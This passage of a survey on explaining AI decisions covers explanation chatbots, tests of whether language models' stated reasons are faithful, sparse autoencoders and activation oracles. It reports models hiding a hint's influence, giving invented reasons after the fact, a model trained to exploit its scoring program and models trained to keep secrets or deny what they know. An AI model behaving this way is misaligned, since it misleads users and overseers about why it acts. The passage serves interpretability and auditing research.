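The instructions are a more serious problem. Everyone knew that the quiz would test whether the explanation contained enough information, but the researchers told only the chat groups to look for what it could not provide. They also gave these groups sample questions on points the quiz later tested, such as whether the explanation covered just one applicant or showed patterns across many. Some of the chat groups' advantage over the baseline group may come from these instructions. The two chat groups had the same instructions, so comparing them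 avoids this problem. Adding a suitable explanation to the warning helped people recognise another 16 per cent of the unanswerable questions with the SHAP chart and 26 per cent with the curves.

The experiment can't show whether the warning is necessary, because it had no fourth group whose chat program supplied the suitable explanation without mentioning the limits of the original. The program in the interviews had worked that way, and Xuan and colleagues left this group out because the interviews had already shown that the approach was unreliable. But that evidence comes from nine people, each of whom used the chat to examine just one explanation. The suitable explanation might produce most of the effect without the warning.

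The study also doesn't test a printed warning. The baseline note described what the explanation showed, not what it left out. A designer could easily add "This chart does not show what would happen if you changed your payment rate" below a SHAP chart. Xuan and colleagues reasonably object to listing every limit, but they found in their interviews that people kept making the same few mistakes, so three or four lines might prevent many of them. The scope-warning group's results suggest that such lines would help somewhat but leave many errors, though people may pay less attention to a printed line than to a reply to their own question.

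Participants took the quiz straight after using the chat, so the study did not measure how long the benefit lasts. The quiz also covered the same kinds of question as the interviews in which the researchers catalogued people's mistakes, and the Navigator's written entries drew on that catalogue. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn the particular limits the system teaches, but not that they become more careful with explanations in general. All the participants judged invented credit applications, and the online experiment did not include counterfactuals.

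### Knowing the scope in advance

The Navigator can only warn people about limits that someone has written down. For each method, a designer has to record what it shows, how it works and which conclusions it can't support. This is feasible for SHAP and ICE curves, because both follow published formulas.

The right entry can depend on the data as well as the method. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the model learned from collinear features, which rise and fall together. Such a ranking can exaggerate the importance of whichever feature the model happens to rely on. Alex's on-time payment rate and the time since his last late payment are probably collinear. The Navigator's entry treats the SHAP chart as a sound basis for ranking his features, so he would see the ranking without a warning.

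The language model can also misinterpret a question and choose the wrong tool. Xuan and colleagues checked 100 of the 1,251 messages people sent to the Navigator and found that it had chosen the right tool for 83. People sent about 12 messages each, so a typical user would have received about two replies based on the wrong tool. The check did not cover whether the Navigator correctly described the limits of the original explanation. A mistaken warning about those limits could be worse than no warning, because it might convince someone that a sound conclusion was unsupported.

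EMCEE, a chatbot that Zhang and colleagues trained to discuss explanations, answers freely, so it does not need a written entry for every method. To keep false statements out of its training conversations, they used a second program to judge whether statements about machine learning were true. The program was right on 79.5 per cent of test sentences. EMCEE can respond to questions that its designers did not anticipate, but nobody has checked its replies against a list of what each explanation can support.

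## Asking a chatbot why it gave its answer

Typing "why?" to a chatbot is probably the most common way to question an AI system today. The user can ask anything, and each question can build on the last reply. TalkToModel and SimXAI answer by running a method such as SHAP on a separate model, so a developer can compare the reply with the method's output. When a user asks a chatbot about its own answer, no explanation method runs. The language model writes the explanation the same way it wrote the answer, by predicting the next word. The explanation may be fluent and sensible but unrelated to what produced the answer.

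If a lender had a language model judge Ines's application, she could ask the model whether her short time in the job had counted against her. Her denial notice didn't answer that question, and Glass-Box would have searched its decision tree for the answer. The model would almost certainly reply, but its reply could be false and still sound as good as a true one.

### A travel assistant that cites the user's own words

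Mathur and Desai give the example of David, who is planning a weekend trip with a chatbot and has mentioned that he likes the outdoors, is on a budget and is travelling with a child. The chatbot recommends a destination, and David asks why. It replies that it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because he had mentioned a child and outdoor activities. David is happy with this and asks nothing more.

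The reply is accurate about what David said, but it doesn't show that either remark affected the recommendation. The model might have suggested the same place to anyone and then picked out the remarks that fitted. The reply also leaves out David's budget, so he can't tell whether it affected the recommendation. Mathur and Desai worry that a reply that fits this well encourages too much trust and gives the user no way to check it. They offer the scenario as an illustration and did not measure how often this happens.

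David could check by starting new conversations that leave out the child and seeing whether the recommendation changes. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so he would need several runs of each version. If the same destination came up in nine of ten conversations that mentioned the child and eight of ten that didn't, mentioning the child made little difference. Few travellers would do this, but researchers use the same procedure to test explanations.

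### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In one case, researchers could compare a chatbot's explanation with what happened inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku on short tasks, including the sum 36 + 59. The model used two routes at the same time. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. The estimate was somewhere in the nineties and the last digit was 5, so the answer had to be 95.

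When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, write the 5, carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic, so its reply describes how people add.

A user would struggle to notice the mistake, because carrying the 1 also gives 95. The reply correctly justifies the answer but misdescribes how the chatbot reached it. For some purposes the justification is enough. Drawing partly on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that people who act on AI advice often need to know why a recommendation makes sense more than how the algorithm reached it. A nurse might find medical reasons for a changed dose more useful than a list of SHAP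 scores. Meske and colleagues see such explanations as a complement to the usual methods. But a sensible reason that played no part in the decision would not help Ines, who might spend a year fixing something that never counted against her.

Claude's accounts of its own working are sometimes accurate. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it described taking the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found that step. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. If the user gave a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there.

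The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model may have done a calculation that the method missed. The evidence for the two addition routes is stronger because the researchers did find them. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words also takes hours of work, so the method can't be used to routinely check chatbot replies.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

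Most tests of a model's stated reasons use only its inputs and outputs. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

They usually apply this test to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The working is a static explanation in one respect, since the model writes it before the user has asked about anything in particular. Its faithfulness is

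$$\frac{\text{answers that switched to the hint and whose reasoning acknowledges it}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}.$$

In 2025, Anthropic ran a well-known version of this test with six kinds of hint, on exam questions from general knowledge to graduate-level science. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of honesty.

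Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

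These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 was in both tests, and its rate was 39 per cent in Anthropic's and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement.

The definition matters a lot. For Young's main figures, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as something the answer depended on. A second method searched for telltale phrases and passed only the remaining cases to three other language models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which reordered the options without adding text.

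| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data list this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

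A chatbot can mention a professor's opinion in its reasoning, then give other grounds for choosing the option the professor favored, without ever presenting the opinion as a reason. A phrase search counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge does not. A reader who wants to know what decided the answer would probably agree with the judge.

Hint tests may also become less useful as models get better at ignoring hints, because researchers then have fewer switched answers to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and quote Anthropic's statement that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Young's 12 models were still easy to sway, though, switching to the hinted option in an average of 20 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

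### The reasoning and the answer

Developers of commercial models often keep the full reasoning private, so a user may see only the final answer. Young therefore searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. About 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts contained these words, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

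Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classifies 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint. In 11.8 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer, so even a user who could read everything it wrote would find no sign of the hint. Young concludes that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint in their answers. However, part of the gap between reasoning and answers could arise because nobody had asked the models to list their influences, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

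### Asking afterwards

A user who sees only the answer can still ask a follow-up question. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what the user would learn by asking. They gave three models 50 requests whose usual answers almost always include one particular item. For example, the usual answer to "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century" includes Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave a mild reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

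Inserting a reason not to mention Einstein into the model's reasoning text usually made the model leave him out, so the reasoning text does affect the answer. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein, and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, mild reason | Inserted reason disclosed, extreme | Inserted reason disclosed, mild |
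|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Most of the other replies gave a plausible reason that had not influenced the answer, such as wanting to cover a range of fields or make room for scientists whom Einstein overshadows. In a smaller comparison, the researchers put the instruction in the user's message instead, and the model correctly said it had left Einstein out because the user asked it to.

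The disclosure rates probably make the models look somewhat worse than they were. Judging by the paper, the researchers seem to have asked the question after every insertion, even when the list still included Einstein and there was nothing to disclose. If none of those replies counted as disclosures, leaving them out would raise DeepSeek-R1's rate from 35 to about 63 per cent for mild reasons, but only from 5 to 7 per cent for extreme ones. The models may not have repeated the extreme reasons because developers train them not to produce hateful text. The mild reasons are a better guide to ordinary use, and the results for them range from poor to fairly good depending on the model.

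### Predicting what the model will do next

An explanation that omits one influence can still be useful. Mayne and colleagues ask whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. In their experiment, a language model judges a record, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is

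$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it has removed a third of the errors, so the NSG is 0.33.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of records. The explanations helped for every model, removing between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors. They removed the largest share of errors on diabetes records (43 per cent) and the smallest on moral dilemmas (6 per cent).

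Any sensible explanation might provide some of this benefit, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For example, a GPT-5 model's explanation might replace a Claude 4.5 model's. Across the five model families they compared, the models' own explanations removed 30 to 36 per cent of the errors, and the replacements removed 28 to 33 per cent. About nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. The remainder is evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

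Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation sounds complete, and only the second run shows that the stated principle had not determined the choice.

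A chatbot's explanations of its answers seem to help people predict its other answers less than they help language models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on a yes-or-no question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to ask about a sports car. People were right 61.4 per cent of the time without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and 63.4 per cent of the time with it, a gain of 14 correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. When language models did the same task, the explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one.

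The participants' comments show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that covered the new question, but misled people when they included a persuasive detail irrelevant to it. One participant, for example, read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and took it as a sign of how the model would judge police officers.

### Training models to explain themselves better

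Developers can train models to give more faithful accounts. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), a model answers a question with a planted hint, and a second model reads its reasoning and predicts what it would answer without the hint. If the prediction is right, the reasoning becomes a good example to train on. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and the rewritten text becomes the good example. A model trained this way may still defer to the Stanford professor, but its reasoning should mention that it did.

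The second model's score at detecting the influence of hints rose by 35 points, but its score on ordinary related questions without hints rose by only 2. The training also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an option instead of for one. So the method mainly taught models to report one known kind of influence, and users mostly wonder about other kinds.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected more varied examples from real conversations. Their program looks for odd behaviour, edits the prompt in several ways and reruns the model to see which edit makes the behaviour disappear. For example, when explaining code that produces random whole numbers from 2 to 11, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the code's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs,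 so the names had misled the model.

They then trained models on follow-up questions about their own answers, such as whether the description would have changed if the settings had been named differently. The reruns provided the correct answer, yes or no. The trained models did much better than before, even on hint tests and on types of conversation that were not in the training data. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that only read the conversation.

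Training on open "why" questions, which people are more likely to ask, worked less well. The larger of two models improved from 59 to 68 per cent at recognising when a hint had decided its answer, but the smaller one did not. The explanations helped weak predictor models and misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider can. They trained two small models on data about their own behaviour and about each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. That seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found a small advantage, but they tested larger models without extra training. If either result holds, a user who pastes the conversation into a different chatbot and asks why the first one answered as it did would get an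 explanation nearly as good as the first chatbot's own.

A yes-or-no prediction is also of limited use, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who can rerun the model can make the edit and see whether the answer changes. Rerunning is the better check whenever the user has a particular influence in mind. An open explanation is most valuable when the user has no specific influence in mind, but training has improved this kind of explanation the least.

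### Agentic interpretability

In the exchanges described so far, the user asks the questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model should take the initiative and teach. They define agentic interpretability by three properties: the model offers help unasked, for instance by suggesting what to explore next; the explanation takes several turns; and the model works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user understand the model better. Cawsey's EDGE also kept a record of what its user knew, but it taught a prepared subject, whereas here the subject is the model itself or something the model has learned.

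The system's picture of the user can be as simple as the conversation so far, in which the user may have mentioned never having studied physics, or it can be an explicit record that the system updates. Without such a picture, Kim and colleagues argue, a model has to guess what a person needs and will either miss it or bury it in a long reply. Their main example is chess, which some programs play with strategies that no human has described. A language model with such a strategy could find out which ideas a player already understands, set puzzles slightly beyond them and introduce the strategy in steps.

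Kim and colleagues concede that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior. They suggest that user and model investigate it together, with the user posing hypothetical cases and the model working through them. They say this may not suit safety-critical uses, where a model might be deceptive. For these they prefer "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals directly.

Errors are easier to detect in the chess example than in David's question about his trip. A player who learns a false chess idea from a model will lose games, but if David gets a false account of why the model made its recommendation, nothing in the conversation will reveal it. A model that stores what David has told it can also produce more explanations that cite his own words.

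Much of the proposal is about why the approach is hard to evaluate. It describes the person as "human-entangled-in-the-loop", meaning that the user's replies help determine what the explanation is. Researchers therefore can't give every user the same explanation, as they could with a SHAP chart. Two users from the same school working on the same project would still ask different things, and the model might answer the same question differently each time. Each run also needs a person, so developers can't improve the method by running it thousands of times on a computer. If the subject is knowledge that no human has, nobody can check directly whether the user has learned it correctly. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) also objects that the explanation depends on the path the conversation takes.

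Unlike a chart or a denial notice, a conversation also leaves no single explanation for other people to inspect. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end. An auditor could read this summary, but the same model would write it, so it could repeat any false account from the conversation.

They propose measuring success indirectly. If the aim is to improve the model, researchers can check whether it improved. If the aim is to learn from the model, researchers can ask the user to predict how it will classify new examples, or check whether a chess player's rating goes up. In a yoked design, a second person would read a replay of the first person's conversation, and comparing their results would show how much the tailoring contributed.

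Kim and colleagues suggest using language models to simulate users for quick and cheap tests during development. But when Hong and Roth gave a language model the same questions as their human participants, its yes-or-no predictions matched the participants' only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. A teaching method that developers tune on simulated users might therefore suit real users much less well.

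## Asking about a model's internal activations

Researchers can examine what a language model computes as it produces an answer, rather than asking it to explain the answer. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, the list has 4,096 numbers.

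Nobody can read such a list directly, so researchers translate it. One method describes activations with a fixed dictionary of patterns, and another trains a second language model to answer questions about them. The dictionary has the same problem as Ines's denial notice, because a concept can affect the model's output without having an entry.

### A dictionary of patterns

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a stock of patterns. Researchers call these patterns features, so in this section a feature is something inside the network and not an input such as income. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, a list of numbers as long as the activations themselves. If $x$ is the activations for one token and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, the rebuilt version is

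$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W_i\|.$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises every active feature, so the network learns to use only a few features at a time.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained.

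A person or a language model has to label the autoencoder's features, using the texts that activate each one most strongly. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. An explanation of a text lists the labels of the features active in it.

Hundreds of features are active on each token, so someone also has to shorten the list, and the strongest features are not always the most influential. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They switched off each feature in turn to see which ones pushed the model towards "sad" instead of "happy". The two most influential features represented sadness and a wish to be alone. When the researchers ranked features by strength instead, sadness dropped out of the top three, behind features for the word "alone" and for "be" in phrases such as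 "want to be". A reader who saw only the three strongest features would not learn that the model had represented sadness.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

Ines's lender could list the four features it left off her notice, but nobody has a complete list of the concepts inside a language model, so gaps in a dictionary are harder to find. Templeton and colleagues looked for gaps by testing sets of things the model clearly knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. They inspected the five most active features for each concept, so they may have missed some that were less active.

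Rarity explains many of the gaps. The researchers counted how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text like the dictionary's training data. Common ones almost always had a feature, while rare ones usually didn't. In a dictionary with $N$ working features, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared slightly less than once in every $N$ tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million working features, because 65 per cent of its features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working features.

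The size of the dictionary also determines how it divides concepts. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. A user looking for one of those narrower concepts in the smallest dictionary will find only a feature for the whole city, while the largest has only features that each cover part of the city.

A missing feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but the reader would have to notice the combination.

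Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) have since reduced this waste in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, keeping more than 90 per cent of their dictionary in use by adjusting unused features towards the activations they were closest to matching. Dictionaries still miss rare concepts, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its makers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes because the program supposedly preferred it. The dictionary had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring program, and it did not reliably help the agents.

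In an earlier version of this test, results were better when the researchers trained the dictionary on the documents that had taught the model about the flaws. But an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model can't choose those documents in advance. Dictionary research continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include early work on "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

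Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, proposed training a language model to take activations as input and answer open-ended questions about them. They used conversations in which a model had been given an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. Because they knew the instruction, they knew the right answer to questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They then trained a copy of the model to give that answer from the activations. Some examples included only activations from the user's message and the reply, so the copy had to infer the instruction from its effects on those activations.

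Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used the same idea with far more varied training data. Their oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's instructions, taken from Pan and colleagues
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations

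A researcher asks a question by typing it after a row of placeholder tokens, and the program adds the recorded activations at the placeholders. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Other models followed coded instructions without revealing them, and there the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52. A third group behaved as if the user were of a particular gender but denied knowing it. The oracle also beat sparse autoencoders, the best earlier method for reading those models. In one of the three tests, however, the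 oracle did worse than a simple method that used no activations, which was to have the model complete a message that began with words such as "The secret is".

All these secrets came from models that researchers had altered for the purpose. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a harder test called PersonaQA. Researchers train a model on biographies of invented people, then give it only a person's name and ask the interpreter for a fact such as the person's favourite food. The name alone doesn't contain the answer. Interpreters trained with the LatentQA method did not do significantly better than chance. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, their oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time for open models, where an untrained copy was right 5 per cent of the time, and 35 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5.

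The open models got more than 80 per cent right when the researchers asked them directly. An oracle is therefore most useful when someone suspects that the model won't answer honestly.

The original method, LatentQA, has also proved difficult to build on. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it from the released code and trained model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists how well such interpreters generalise as one of LatentQA's technical challenges.

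### Is the model treating the user as a child?

Chatbots' internal activations contain information about their users. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) extracted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open model. *What Kind of User Are You* (2025), a conference poster, used four age groups, including "child".

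Suppose a user types "How do volcanoes work? It's for my project", and a chatbot replies in short, cheerful sentences. The chatbot's developer wants to know whether the model inferred that the user was a child.

The developer using a dictionary runs the autoencoder on the message and might get four labels: "volcanoes", "school assignments", "requests for an explanation" and "informal writing". No label mentions a child. The model may not have represented the user's age, or the dictionary may lack a feature for it or have split "child" into several narrower features. The feature labeled "school assignments" might even be the pattern the model uses for children, with a label that describes only part of it. Real labels can be as indirect. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the instructions implied that the user was male, and the most relevant active features included the names "Jeff"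 and "Luis".

The developer gives an activation oracle the activations from the same message and asks, "Does the model think the user is a child?" The oracle might answer that the user is a child working on a school project. The developer can then ask how old the child is, or whether the model expects a parent to be present. But anyone who read the words "my project" might also have guessed that the user was a child.

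Even a correct "yes" would show only that the model represented the user as a child. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* found that a small Llama model encoded the user's age group but did poorly at acknowledging it or acting on it. To find out whether the representation affected the reply, the developer has to change the representation and run the model again. *What Kind of User Are You* reports that the same request produced very different replies after such edits. If the dictionary has a suitable feature, the developer can switch it off. The oracle returns only a sentence, so the developer needs another method to make the edit.

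### Controls for guessing

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles on tasks related to AI safety, mostly with poor results. Even a correct answer can come from reconstructing the text and answering from that, a problem researchers call text inversion. Activations carry a lot of information about nearby words, and about 600,000 of the million training examples taught the oracles to recover those words. An oracle is also a capable language model and may answer from general knowledge.

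Several controls can detect this. Applied to the volcano question, they would work as follows.

| Control | What the developer does | Sign of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Gives an ordinary language model the message without activations | It does as well as the oracle |
| No activations | Asks the oracle the question with nothing at the placeholders | It still answers "child" |
| Same words, different context | Puts the message after "I'm eight" in one chat and "I'm a teacher" in another, then uses only the activations from the message | The oracle gives the same answer for both |
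| Swapped options | Asks "child or adult?" and then "adult or child?" | The answer depends on the order |

The "same words" control is especially informative because the text is identical and only the model's internal state can differ. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, and picked out 54 neutral phrases that appeared in its reasoning on both versions. For 53 of these phrases, the oracle gave the same classification on both versions. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when nothing was missing.

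The researchers also asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 per cent of its answers were both correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. In an experiment with only 15 cases, they planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning. Some of the oracle's answers changed correctly, but all of those answers repeated a keyword from just before the tested words.

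The no-activation control showed that an oracle can answer from general knowledge instead of from the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles built on Qwen, a Chinese model, whether Qwen was hiding information about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The oracles sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. They had learned about these events in their original training, and their later training on questions seems to have weakened the censorship. The later conference abstract, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that researchers routinely include this control and tasks that text inversion can't solve.

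A simpler method is to swap the order of the options. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle, with the options in both orders, whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. The researchers average the results, so a preference for whichever option comes last cancels out.

### Better training and remaining blind spots

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to create training data that gave the oracle no incentive to guess. A language model split another model's reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero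 represents chance. The researchers saw substantial gains on the "same words" control, which is one of the tests, but they describe the improvement in capability as marginal.

They also argue that some earlier scores underrated the oracles, because the oracles tend to answer "no" to any yes-or-no question. On a test of whether a model was giving in to a user's opinion, the original oracle was right 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. But given one random case where "yes" was correct and one where "no" was correct, it would assign "yes" a higher probability in the first case 83 per cent of the time. The bias towards "no" can't explain all the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues used the same ranking measure in a similar test and got only 60 per cent. They tested a larger model on 20 prompts, so the two figures are hard to compare.

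Asking the same question repeatedly can filter out unstable guesses. On the hidden-word task, a single answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the words that at least eight out of ten answers agreed on, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases passed this filter. Out of 100 cases, a researcher would get about 18 right answers and one wrong one, compared with 47 right and 53 wrong from single answers. Repetition would not help with the volcano question if the oracle inferred "child" from "my project" every time.

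Trained interpreters can also have gaps. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied oracles trained on the activations of models that each hid a particular word. According to a post on the work, each oracle was very poor at recovering the word hidden by the model it had been trained on. One possible reason is that the word affected all the training activations but never helped answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. A developer can search a dictionary's labels for a missing entry, but this kind of gap is harder to notice because the oracle still gives an answer.

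### Descriptions that nobody asked for

A question can suggest its own answer, as when the developer asks whether the user is a child. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore removed the question. In their natural language autoencoders, one copy of a model describes activations in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so a description that leaves out important content scores badly. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

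The method gives a static explanation with an unlimited vocabulary. It helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which translated questions had untranslated answers. The researchers doubt they would have thought to ask an oracle about this. Agents with these descriptions also did better at investigating the model that exploited its scoring program, even without access to that model's training data.

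The descriptions often contain false details, though. One named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records in general. The researchers found that true claims recurred more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting true claims damaged the rebuilt activations more than deleting false ones. The deletion test was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Both results come from claims about the text, which the researchers could check, and may not hold for claims about what the model was thinking.

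When the researchers trained these systems further to answer questions, earlier problems returned. Rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 per cent. Made-up claims, stated confidently, were also harder to spot than in the unprompted descriptions, because the oracle could fit them to the question.

### Free questions with a fixed vocabulary

Huang and colleagues built a system that converts each token's activations into 16 active features from a dictionary of 32,768. A language model then answers the user's open-ended questions using only those features. The component that picks the features doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor them to the expected answer.

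The researchers trained the system on questions about 78 attributes that a chatbot might assume about its user, such as employment, and tested it on age and gender, which were not in its training data. With enough training, it matched a LatentQA model that had access to all the activations. A version built on an ordinary sparse autoencoder did poorly, so the dictionary had to be trained together with the model that reads it.

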